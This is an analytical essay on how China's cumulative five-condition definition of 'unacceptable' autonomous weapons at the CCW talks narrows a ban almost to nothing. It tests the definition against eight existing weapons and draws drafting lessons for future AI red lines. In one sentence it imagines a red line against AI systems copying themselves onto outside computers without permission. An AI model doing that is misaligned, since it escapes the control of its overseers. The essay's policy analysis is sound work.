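# China's narrow definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons and how to keep AI red lines from being emptied the same way

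## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and what China submitted

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since 2014, states have disputed the exact definition at the United Nations in Geneva, where delegates call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Many governments want a treaty, but the United States and Russia have resisted one. China has supported a legal ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it has described those weapons by five conditions, and few if any real weapons meet all five.

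A hollow prohibition is a ban whose definition covers almost nothing that anyone has, is building or wants. A state can get credit for supporting one without giving anything up, and no army has to change its plans.

The same could happen to an AI red line, which is a behaviour, capability or use of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. Suppose governments agreed to forbid AI systems that copy themselves onto outside computers without permission. They could all endorse the line in public, then define "copy themselves" in a way that no system will ever meet. China's proposal on autonomous weapons is worth studying before anyone drafts such a line, partly because it is well documented. China has put its position in writing five times since 2016, and the position has changed over that time.

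### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which was adopted in 1980 and had 128 parties in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention itself bans no weapons. Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, describes it as a "chapeau" with five annexed protocols, to which more can be added. Each protocol covers one kind of weapon or hazard, such as mines or incendiary weapons. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols, and a protocol binds only the states that have accepted it. A CCW ban on autonomous weapons would therefore most likely take the form of a sixth protocol.

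China has twice named the fourth protocol, on blinding laser weapons, as a model. States adopted it in 1995, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban on autonomous weapons, cites it as a pre-emptive ban. The most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

The parties meet every year and hold a Review Conference every fifth year, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, calls this a de facto veto that tends to produce "lowest common denominator outcomes", or no outcome.

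On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly to call on the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument on LAWS. Five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Three weeks later, the CCW's Review Conference, which decides by consensus rather than by majority vote, ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Consensus also encourages narrow definitions. A ban needs the agreement of the states most likely to own the weapon, and the easiest way to win that agreement is to define the weapon so that nothing they own meets the definition. This can happen without bad faith, because delegates who have spent ten years without a result may accept a narrow text as the only one nobody will object to.

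### What the expert group does

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the CCW's parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. Informal meetings took place from 2014 to 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then replaced them with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The conference was held on 12–16 December 2016, according to the CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016).

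Any interested state can take part, as can UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross and registered non-governmental organisations, although the name suggests a small panel of specialists. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, recorded in *Report on Activities* (2018) that 84 countries attended the April 2018 session. Campaigners may attend and speak, but the CCW does not accept working papers from them. The working papers that states submit are the main written record of where each government stands, but they are not binding, even on the states that wrote them.

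The group's original mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" concerning LAWS, as quoted in a 2018 statement by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS. It did not commit anyone to a treaty. By the end of 2025 the delegates were drafting provisions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a running draft dated 18 December, contains "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result would be binding. The delegates had also agreed that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. In November 2026 the group received two more years to work out an instrument, with its legal form still undecided.

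### The 2016 paper, the 2018 paper and the statement of 13 April 2018

The first document in the Chinese series, *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference*, is dated 12 December 2016 and contains no list of conditions. In it, China complained that LAWS still had no clear and agreed definition and asked delegates to settle one before anything else. China argued that they should decide how to measure levels of autonomy and how autonomy differs from automation and remote control. It also wanted "a strict definition" of the human role, and rejected "meaningful human control", a phrase many other delegations liked, as too vague to provide one.

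In 2016, China criticized LAWS as a whole class. It doubted that they could tell soldiers from civilians, said they were incapable of proportionate decisions (weighing civilian harm against military gain), and expected them to make wars easier to start and more frequent. It noted that states already review new weapons for legality, but that these reviews differ from country to country and are not binding. It concluded that the law had a gap and supported filling it with a binding protocol of the same kind as the one on blinding lasers. China's wording referred to use from the start, with the protocol covering "issues related to the use of LAWS".

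The second document is a position paper for the GGE's session of 9–13 April 2018, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it as "Position Paper". The five conditions first appear here. China characterised LAWS by: lethality, autonomy throughout the whole task, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect, and evolution, meaning that the device learns and extends its functions beyond what humans expect.

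The paper added the conditions but left out China's earlier support for a binding protocol, a change Kania (2018) identified in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* by comparing the two texts a few days after the session. China instead called for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms" and warned against any prejudged outcome that might impede the development of AI.

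Other delegations were also discussing some of the five conditions that week. According to the GGE on LAWS's *Chair’s summary of the discussion* (2018), delegations disagreed over whether lethality was essential, whether a "stop button" should count as a characteristic, how much weight to give self-learning, and whether the weapons existed yet. The chair recorded a feeling that the group could leave those points for later. China had already answered most of them in its paper, each time in the way that made the category smaller.

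On Friday 13 April, the last day of the session, the Chinese delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems. The announcement put China on the campaign's list of countries calling for a ban, which grew from 22 to 26 that week. It also set China apart from the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had all explicitly rejected negotiating new law on these weapons.

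The campaign asked the delegation what the ban would cover. On the same day Wareham, in her *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), welcomed China's support and told the meeting that China had confirmed its call was "limited to use only". In a later report, she wrote that China would ban using fully autonomous weapons, but not developing or producing them. Under such a ban, a state could design, test, mass-produce and stockpile these weapons as long as it didn't use them. The campaign was asking states to forbid development and production as well. Still, a use-only proposal was not out of place at the CCW, whose full title refers to prohibitions or restrictions on the *use* of certain weapons.

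Accounts of China's stance in 2018 can seem to contradict each other because its paper and its speech, only days apart, differed. The paper offered a definition but did not propose a ban, and the speech supported a ban but left the weapons undefined. Kania therefore rightly stresses that the paper omitted a binding agreement. Qiao-Franco and Bode, in a journal article quoted in the online post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, are also right that China continued to endorse one in 2018 while proposing a "somewhat narrow" definition. Neither account establishes whether the delegation meant "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems" to cover only weapons with all five characteristics, though that is the natural way to read the paper and speech together. Four years later, China put the definition and the ban in a single document.

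### From military AI in general to "unacceptable" weapons

Before that, on 13 December 2021, the opening day of the Sixth Review Conference, China submitted a position paper on military AI as a whole. Li Song, the Chinese disarmament ambassador, called it China's first proposal on regulating military uses of AI and the first of its kind in the CCW, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2021). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the paper as CCW/CONF.VI/WP.2, dated 20 December.

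China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) is broader than its predecessors but less demanding. It does not include the five characteristics, call for a ban, or use the words "autonomous weapons". China asked countries, especially major ones, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek "absolute military advantage". It added a positive standard that weapon systems must be under human control, with efforts to ensure that humans can suspend them at any time, and that humans must bear final responsibility. It also proposed "tiered and categorized regulation", meaning rules that vary with the kind of system. The following year, China used both ideas as the permissive half of a larger scheme.

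*Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) is the fullest statement China has made on the subject. It proposes to sort autonomous weapons into two classes, "unacceptable" and "acceptable", and to "prohibit the unacceptable parts and regulate the acceptable parts". China first circulated the text in July 2022, and the UN issued it on 9 August as CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6.

The two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons outright and regulates the rest, is not unique to China. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing states, asked in 2018 for a binding instrument containing both prohibitions and regulations, and Norway used nearly the same words in 2026. States that agree on this structure can still disagree widely about how much to put in each tier.

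China's upper tier consists of weapons with all five characteristics from 2018, which China repeated almost word for word. For these it proposed that states "work to reach a legal instrument", following the blinding-laser protocol. The lower tier consists of weapons that may be highly autonomous but are always under human control, that humans can suspend at any time, and that comply with the laws of war. China proposed no common international rule for this tier. Countries would "decide on their own specific measures" based on their national situation, train their personnel and exchange experience. China justified keeping the ban small by saying that general prohibitions or restrictions "may undermine the legitimate defense capabilities of countries".

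Unlike in 2018, the call for a legal ban was now in writing, next to the conditions. The text no longer mentioned the use-only limit, though China did not say that it had given the limit up. The phrase "prohibit such weapons systems" leaves open whether building and storing them would be allowed.

China also changed what the five characteristics described. In 2018 they described LAWS as a whole, so a weapon lacking one of them was, as Kania observed, technically not a LAWS and fell outside the subject of the talks. In 2022 they described only the unacceptable class, and China added that its classification would not hamper further discussion of how to define LAWS. This was a real concession to states that wanted to discuss a wider range of weapons, but it did not widen the ban.

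### What became of the scheme by 2025

The latest paper in the series is China's *Working paper* (CCW/MSP/2025/WP.15). China wrote it for the annual meeting of CCW parties on 12–14 November 2025 but submitted it late, and the UN dated it 27 November. Much of it concerns landmine clearance. On LAWS, China called the CCW "the most appropriate forum", supported continuing the GGE's discussions under its existing mandate, and hoped for substantive progress as soon as possible.

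It omitted the 2022 scheme's five characteristics and two classes, and it did not call for a ban. When China listed its earlier contributions, it named the 2021 paper on military AI and a paper on the ethics of AI, but not WP.6. China had submitted the ethics paper in November 2022, according to China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI’s Military Applications* (2022).

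This should not be read as a withdrawal. China introduced the list with "such as", so it did not present the list as complete, and a general paper for an annual meeting would not be expected to contain a detailed definition. In the *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), delivered in the General Assembly's First Committee a month earlier, China supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" and said that states should first agree on working characterisations and on the scope of regulation. This is close to what it had asked for in 2016. Over nine years, China has supported a binding text, stopped supporting it and then supported it again with qualifications, while its insistence on settling the definition first has hardly changed.

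WP.6 remains the most specific account of what China would ban, and China has neither repeated nor retracted it. It is also still compatible with the direction of the talks. The GGE's rolling text of December 2025 provisionally characterises a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This definition is based on what a system does, not on how advanced it is, and does not mention learning or a weapon that nobody can switch off. It is far wider than China's characterisation of 2018, but China can accept it because, since 2022, its five conditions have applied only to the weapons it would prohibit, and a broad definition of LAWS does not change them.

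## The five conditions and how they combine

WP.6, China's 2022 working paper, distinguishes banned weapons from accepted ones in three short paragraphs. Paragraph 11 lists the five conditions, paragraph 12 proposes a ban on weapons that meet all of them, and paragraph 13 describes the weapons China would accept. China labeled its own English version "Unofficial Translation", and the UN's text has the same wording, so any reading that depends on a single English word needs other support.

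### What each condition requires

Lethality is the easiest condition to meet. China defines it as "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means", which fits most weapons an army takes into combat, and no law forbids a weapon merely for being lethal. China argued that the CCW is not intended to prohibit all conventional weapons, and that straying from lethality in the discussion would go against its goal. This argument is weak because the blinding-laser protocol that China takes as its model bans a weapon built to blind people, not to kill them. Lethality is also a poor technical criterion. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) leaves "lethal" out of its definition because the word describes a weapon's use and effects rather than its design. The same drone could carry a charge large enough to kill on one flight and a radio jammer on the next.

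The condition on autonomy is much harder to meet because it requires "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". Bruun still counts a weapon as autonomous if an operator is watching and could override it, but under China's wording such a weapon falls outside the ban as soon as the operator does anything. Anand and Puscas (2023), in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a comparison written for the UN's disarmament research institute, think the "process" is probably the "killing chain" of observation, orientation, decision and action that China describes elsewhere in its paper. If so, a person who performs any one of those steps takes the weapon outside the ban. The order to start the mission presumably doesn't count as intervention, because China writes of autonomous weapons carrying out missions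 "assigned by human beings". If it did count, no weapon sent out by a person could meet the condition.

Armies want weapons that come close to this. A weapon that needs no radio link is hard to jam and can attack in places too dangerous for troops, which Bruun counts among the key military advantages of autonomy. There is dispute over whether the law already forbids such weapons. Anand and Puscas found two proposals from 2022, one from 23 delegations, whose sponsors considered it unlawful for a weapon to select and attack targets without any human control. According to Bruun, others argue that the law does not require constant supervision as long as users can exercise judgement about the situation during the attack.

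Impossibility of termination means that "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation". It is hard to imagine a commander wanting such a weapon. An army could not stop it to honour a surrender or ceasefire, correct a mistaken target, or save its own troops if it malfunctioned. The Chinese military is especially unlikely to want one. Kania describes a command culture in which leaders prize centralised control and hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom, and Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, identify the primacy of "Party-led human control" as a defining principle of the Chinese debate.

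Designers might still leave out an abort command, because an enemy could jam the radio link that carries it. But the condition is met only if there is "no way" to terminate the mission. A timer that ends the mission after twenty minutes is arguably a way to terminate it, and so is a stop command that works only at short range.

The law on weapons that nobody can call off is not entirely clear. In January 2024, SIPRI brought military lawyers, policy advisers and other experts to Stockholm to judge hypothetical loitering munitions, which are weapons that circle over an area until they find a target. Bruun reports that many participants thought controlling a weapon includes being able to cancel the attack until the last minute. Others said constant supervision and the ability to intervene were desirable but not legally required.

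China's definition includes indiscriminate killing: the device carries out its mission of "killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of war, already clearly prohibits indiscriminate attacks (the text is in Crimes of War's *Art 51*). An attack is indiscriminate if the attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective, use a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or use a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the same definition in Rule 12 of its study of customary law and finds that it applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. China is a party to the protocol, as Gerald Mako notes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026).

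China's condition is narrower than the existing rule. A weapon can be legally indiscriminate because it is too inaccurate, even if it is designed to tell soldiers from civilians. The experts in Stockholm generally agreed that an autonomous weapon that identified its targets correctly half the time or less would probably be indiscriminate in all circumstances. Such a weapon could be illegal to use and still not be "unacceptable", because it is meant to attack a particular kind of target and so does not kill "regardless of" its target, even if it often gets the target wrong. Few armies would want a weapon that did meet the condition, since it would also attack the soldiers who launched it, though a group that wanted only to spread terror might use one.

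Article 51(4) governs attacks and does not forbid anyone to build or store a weapon, so a new treaty could still go further by banning production. In 2018 China described a ban limited to use, which would not go further than the present rule.

Evolution requires the device to learn "through interaction with the environment" and to expand its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations". Engineers call learning after activation "online learning". According to Bruun, developers prevent it in most known military uses of machine learning by freezing the system when training ends. An army might like a weapon that adapted to new camouflage during a war, but it would have much less use for one whose new abilities surprised its own officers.

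SIPRI's experts disagreed about machine learning in general. When the organisers told them that machine learning had raised an anti-tank munition's accuracy from 85 to 95 per cent, about half still rejected its use as too hard to understand and predict. They agreed far more about online learning, and most considered a weapon that used it to recognise targets impermissible in any context. Several governments, including the United States, Japan and Austria, also hold that nobody can lawfully use an autonomous weapon whose effects they cannot reasonably anticipate. Most of the experts would have banned such a weapon for online learning alone, whereas China's definition would cover it only if the learning also produced surprising results and the weapon met four other conditions.

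"Human expectations" is also hard to apply. China does not specify whose expectations count, or when to measure them. A developer who expects a weapon to invent new tactics could argue that no tactic it invents exceeds expectations. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a Chinese glossary from CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University, words the condition as "exceeding human prediction". A weapon could meet that condition more easily, since people can expect a system to improve without being able to predict how. China seems to have recognised the difficulty, because in paragraph 12 it encourages "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

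### Why "all" matters more than any one condition

Other proposals made in 2022 would ban weapons that meet far fewer conditions. According to Anand and Puscas's comparison, Chile and Mexico wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Eight states, including Argentina, drafted a protocol against weapons designed to attack outside meaningful human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would also ban weapons for unpredictability alone. Its Chinese-language position paper, *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的立场*, recommends expressly prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons, notably because of their indiscriminate effects.

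China would ban only weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Separate laws against driving drunk, driving without a licence, and driving at night without lights would each apply to many drivers. A single law against doing all three at once would apply to almost none, although it would describe a far worse driver. Similarly, a list like China's can sound severe but be lenient, because each added condition describes a more frightening weapon while reducing the number of weapons that qualify.

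It also gives a manufacturer several ways to avoid the definition. A weapon that can tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones falls outside it, as Kania pointed out in 2018, and so does one with even limited human involvement or a failsafe that shuts it down when it malfunctions. Some of these changes are easy to make. An engineer could add a stop command to an otherwise unchanged weapon, and it would no longer be unacceptable, even if nobody ever used the command.

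Seven European states, including France and Germany, also drafted narrowly. In the same month, they proposed to outlaw weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". "Completely" is as absolute as "entire", and an army could probably avoid that ban by keeping a commander formally in charge. But unlike China's definition, the European text does not also require the weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate and self-improving.

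### "Include but not limited to"

China introduces the list by saying that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to the following". Lawyers normally add such a phrase to widen a rule. If a park bans "vehicles, including but not limited to cars and motorcycles", the phrase lets the park-keeper turn away a lorry. The phrase widens the ban because the listed items are examples, any one of which is enough for the ban to apply.

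In a cumulative list, the same phrase has the opposite effect. If the ban applies only to weapons with features A, B, C, D and E, and negotiators then add F, a weapon must have all six to be banned. The ban can never cover more weapons than before, and will usually cover fewer. So a delegate who reads the phrase as a promise that the ban can grow may have misunderstood it.

Another reading is that the five conditions are together sufficient for a ban, but not each necessary. In paragraph 12, China writes that weapons with all five characteristics "clearly" have "anti-human characteristics", and that states could work to prohibit them. Taken strictly, this does not rule out banning weapons that meet only some of the conditions, just as a doctor who says that a patient with five particular symptoms clearly has measles has not ruled out measles in a patient with four. On this reading, China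 named the plainest case and left the harder ones for later, and the phrase "not limited to" leaves room for them.

But most of the evidence favours the cumulative reading. If the characteristics of a class "should include" five things, the natural inference is that its members have all five. China also took this view when the GGE discussed the paper on 25 July 2022. Canada worried that the emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons. China replied that the five features "cannot be singled out and must be taken together", in the words of Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, and that it therefore saw no problem with listing lethality. This confirms Canada's concern, because if a weapon must have all five features to be banned, a non-lethal weapon with the other four is outside the ban.

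The Tsinghua glossary supports the same conclusion, and it helps with the worry about translation because CISS cites the Chinese-language version of the working paper. CISS translates it as saying that unacceptable systems "should meet, but not be limited to," the five characteristics. The word "meet" suggests that the characteristics are requirements rather than examples. This reading is also consistent with China's stated wish to keep the ban small.

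The rival reading is right that China never wrote "only". China has not declared that a weapon with four of the five features is acceptable, and it could agree to ban one later without contradicting its paper. But it has not proposed to do so, and the only weapons it has offered to prohibit are those with all five. If the five are sufficient, as paragraph 12 implies, then a weapon needs no sixth feature to be banned, and "not limited to" does not change what the ban covers. The phrase may simply mean that these weapons will have other features as well.

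### Sixteen combinations

Counting the possible combinations shows how much the two classes leave out. For a lethal weapon, four yes-or-no questions remain: whether it is under human control, whether people can stop it, whether it kills indiscriminately, and whether it evolves beyond expectations. These questions have 16 possible sets of answers.

Under China's test, a weapon is acceptable if it is always under human control, can be suspended at any time and complies with the law of war. None of these requirements concerns learning, so a weapon that evolves could still pass.

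| Under human control? | Can people stop it? | Indiscriminate? | Class if it evolves | Class if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Unacceptable | Neither |
| No | No | No | Neither | Neither |
| No | Yes | Yes | Neither | Neither |
| No | Yes | No | Neither | Neither |
| Yes | No | Yes | Neither | Neither |
| Yes | No | No | Neither | Neither |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither | Neither |
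| Yes | Yes | No | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Of the sixteen combinations, one is unacceptable, two are acceptable, and thirteen are neither. If any one of the four bad answers were enough for a ban, fifteen would be unacceptable. The two rules differ only in whether "and" or "or" joins the conditions. Under China's rule, adding a sixth condition would double the number of combinations to 32 and still leave only one banned.

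Of the thirteen in the middle, seven are indiscriminate, so the law of war already forbids attacking with them. The other six can distinguish between targets but lack human control, a means of stopping them, or both. Much of the argument in Geneva is about weapons like these six, and China's scheme does not settle whether they are acceptable.

China wrote of "two categories", which suggests that every weapon, including the thirteen, should fit into one or the other. But the two definitions don't settle where the thirteen belong. A weapon with no human control doesn't meet the definition of an acceptable system, and if it can be switched off, it doesn't meet the definition of an unacceptable one either. Mako, in the Lieber Institute analysis, assumes that any weapon outside the ban is permitted as long as it has "appropriate" human involvement. That is probably how it would work in practice,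 because a treaty prohibits only what it names. A government that objected to one of the six would have to find some other rule against it.

The sixteen combinations are not equally likely, so one in sixteen does not mean that the ban covers 6 per cent of weapons. Some combinations may not make sense. It is hard to see how a weapon could be under human control if nobody can stop it, and excluding the four combinations that include both conditions leaves twelve, nine of them in neither class. A weapon that keeps exceeding human expectations probably could not be "reliable and manageable", as paragraph 13 requires. If it could not, only one combination is acceptable and one more falls in neither class.

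The table's most serious simplification is treating human control as yes or no. China's ban covers only weapons that operate without human intervention during the entire task, while its acceptable class requires human control always. A weapon whose operator approves the target area and then loses contact is under some human control, so it fits neither description. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) finds that China's understanding of the relationship between people and machines "encompasses many shades of grey". If the table allowed three answers for control (never, sometimes and always), it would have 24 combinations, of which one would still be unacceptable, two acceptable and 21 in neither class. The same gap exists between having "no way" to stop a weapon and being able to suspend it "at any time", since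 an operator may be able to recall a drone only during the first ten minutes of its flight.

### Five devices that narrow a ban

WP.6 illustrates five drafting devices that could appear in any ban. None of them proves bad faith, because drafters can end up with all five by trying to be precise or by adding whatever each delegation asks for.

- Cumulative conditions. The drafters join the conditions with "and", so that a weapon which lacks any one of them escapes. Delegates who each add the feature that worries them most may believe they are strengthening the text while they shrink it.

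- Absolute terms. Words such as "entire" and "no way" turn a matter of degree into all or nothing. A token human act is then worth as much as real supervision, because either one defeats the condition.

- Conditions nobody wants. If the ban requires a feature that every army would avoid for its own reasons, such as a weapon its owner cannot call off, the ban is hollow. A condition of this kind can still be useful as one ground for a ban among several, in case somebody does build such a weapon by mistake. The harm comes from making it compulsory.

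- Conditions already illegal. Treaties often repeat existing law, and doing so can make the law clearer or extend it from use to production. But if every banned weapon must have a feature that already makes its use unlawful, the treaty cannot forbid any use that was lawful before.

- An unassigned middle. The drafters define the worst cases and the best cases and leave the rest without a class. States can then endorse both definitions while disagreeing about every weapon in between, and each government is left to classify its own.

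## Which existing weapons the definition covers

A coverage test applies a definition to a fixed list of cases and counts how many meet it. Armies and manufacturers keep many details of their weapons secret, but a weapon must meet all five of China's conditions to be banned, so one well-established fact about it is often enough to show that the ban doesn't cover it.

### Eight weapons

Many warships, including Chinese ones, carry a close-in gun that shoots at incoming missiles in the last seconds before they hit. Sailors would be too slow to aim it, so in automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires by itself while the crew watches and can switch it off. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision.

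Harpy, made by the Israeli company IAI, attacks radars. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, describes how it works. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. Harpy circles, compares the signals it picks up with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, and dives when one matches. If the radar stops transmitting, Harpy breaks off the attack. China bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s and has since exhibited a similar weapon of its own, the ASN-301. The results for Harpy below should also apply to the ASN-301 if it chooses targets the same way.

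SPICE-250 is a guided bomb from Rafael, another Israeli company. In its automatic mode, it compares its camera images with target types it learned before the strike. Its users decide beforehand whether it may attack a secondary target.

The best-known allegation that an autonomous weapon has attacked people concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that circles and then dives. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, quotes a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on fighting in Libya the year before. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces, and that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". The passage doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 picked out a person and attacked. The word "or" leaves unclear which aircraft did what, the panel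 also wrote that the forces were "remotely engaged", and a weapon that doesn't require a data link may still have one.

The other four entries describe types of weapon rather than particular models. Ukrainian units fly drones whose pilot chooses a target on screen and whose software then steers the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the link. Armed ground robots are mostly remote-controlled, as was the rifle-carrying robot dog that Chinese troops took to a 2024 exercise in Cambodia. A sensor-fused artillery shell releases small charges that scan the ground for vehicles and fire at what they find. A simple contact mine floats at its mooring and explodes when a ship touches it.

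The table assesses each weapon in its most autonomous reported use. A question mark means the answer depends on how one reads the condition or on unconfirmed facts. For the Kargu-2, "no" under the last two conditions means only that the panel's passage contains no evidence that the weapon meets them.

| Weapon | Lethal? | No human control during the whole task? | No way to stop it? | Kills regardless of target? | Evolves beyond expectations? | Conditions met |
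|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in ship gun | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | ? | No | No | 2 or 3 |
| SPICE-250 | Yes | ? | ? | No | No | 1 to 3 |
| Kargu-2, as alleged | Yes | ? | ? | No | No | 1 to 3 |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Yes | No | ? | No | No | 1 or 2 |
| Remote-controlled ground robot | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| Sensor-fused shell | Yes | Yes | ? | No | No | 2 or 3 |
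| Contact sea mine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |

None of the eight weapons meets all five conditions, and none would even if every question mark were a "yes". The critics are right, at least about this list, which is small but includes weapons that people often cite as the most autonomous in service.

The evolution condition alone excludes all eight weapons. If China dropped that condition, its ban would cover only the contact mine. If China also dropped the indiscriminate-killing condition, the ban would cover between one and five of the weapons, depending on how the question marks are resolved.

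The mine comes closest to meeting China's definition, even though it is the least intelligent weapon in the table and navies used it before the First World War. It cannot tell a warship from a ferry, and no command can call it off once a crew has laid it. China's conditions mostly describe a weapon that is out of control, which doesn't require it to be advanced. China would probably object that a mine isn't an autonomous weapon at all, since it has described weapons that wait for something to set them off as non-autonomous.

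### The same weapons under a functional definition

A functional definition classifies a weapon by what it does, however simple or advanced it is. The ICRC (2022) counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The GGE on LAWS used a similar definition in December 2025 and added that a weapon still counts if an operator has set its target parameters.

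Target selection matters because the law requires verification before an attack. The Lieber Institute article explains that a commander who has decided that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets must still verify that the particular object about to be hit is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van". With Harpy, people decide in advance which radars are lawful targets, but the weapon makes that last check itself, even though it uses only a stored library and learns nothing.

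In September 2026, the GGE adopted a final wording, which is quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari. That wording defines a LAWS as a combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. A further paragraph keeps weapons in the category even if someone uses them without killing anyone.

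The new text also excludes a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or a specific group of targets. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records Norway's understanding that an order to attack one vehicle with a known licence plate, or "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road", would take the weapon outside the definition. An order to attack any enemy vehicle would not. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair took a similar view before the group adopted the text, saying that a system is still a LAWS if people choose only a category and the system decides which members of it to attack.

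| Weapon | ICRC definition and GGE text of 2025 | GGE text of 2026 | China's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in ship gun | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | No |
| SPICE-250 | Yes | Depends on the mission | No |
| Kargu-2 | If the allegation is true | If the allegation is true | No |
| Drone with terminal guidance | No | No | No |
| Remote-controlled ground robot | No | No | No |
| Sensor-fused shell | Yes | Depends on the mission | No |
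| Contact sea mine | Disputed | Disputed | No |

The ICRC's definition covers between four and six of the eight weapons, and the 2026 text covers between two and six. The count for the 2026 text is less certain because its exclusion depends on the order given as well as the weapon. For example, the 2026 text excludes a sensor-fused shell that a gunner fires at Norway's convoy but covers the same shell fired at a wood where tanks might be hiding.

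This comparison is a little unfair to China, because since 2022 its five conditions have defined only the weapons it would ban. The ICRC and the GGE are describing the weapons that an agreement would govern, most of which would stay legal. It would be fairer to compare China's ban with another ban.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as those with a target profile that represents people. Of the eight weapons, this ban would cover at most the Kargu-2, and only if the allegation is true. The ICRC's other proposed ban, on unpredictable autonomous weapons, is hard to apply to this list without test results.

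The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also leave out most existing weapons. But it would cover a weapon that UN investigators thought had already been used, and that armies have an obvious reason to want. The ICRC also fears that such weapons would spread to police forces and armed groups. A ban can therefore be meaningful even if it covers very few weapons in service today.

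China would leave each country to regulate its own remaining weapons, but the ICRC proposes a common rule that autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Under this rule, Harpy could still attack radars, but SPICE-250 could not search for a bus that had carried soldiers in the morning, because by the afternoon the bus might be carrying civilians again.

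### When a functional definition covers too much

The functional definitions in the table have the opposite fault. They all cover the ship gun, because it selects and attacks targets by itself, but few people think it should be illegal, since it protects a crew from missiles and usually fires over open sea.

Its defensive role would not exempt it. As the chair explained, the GGE's wording depends on what a system can do, and the group had considered and rejected proposals based on design purpose or primary function. In 2022, China had asked for offensive weapons to be treated separately from defensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment separately from those aimed at people. The distinction between equipment and people is useful, and the ICRC's proposed ban relies on something like it. The distinction between offense and defense is harder to apply, because a gun that defends a ship can also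 protect it while it sails to an invasion.

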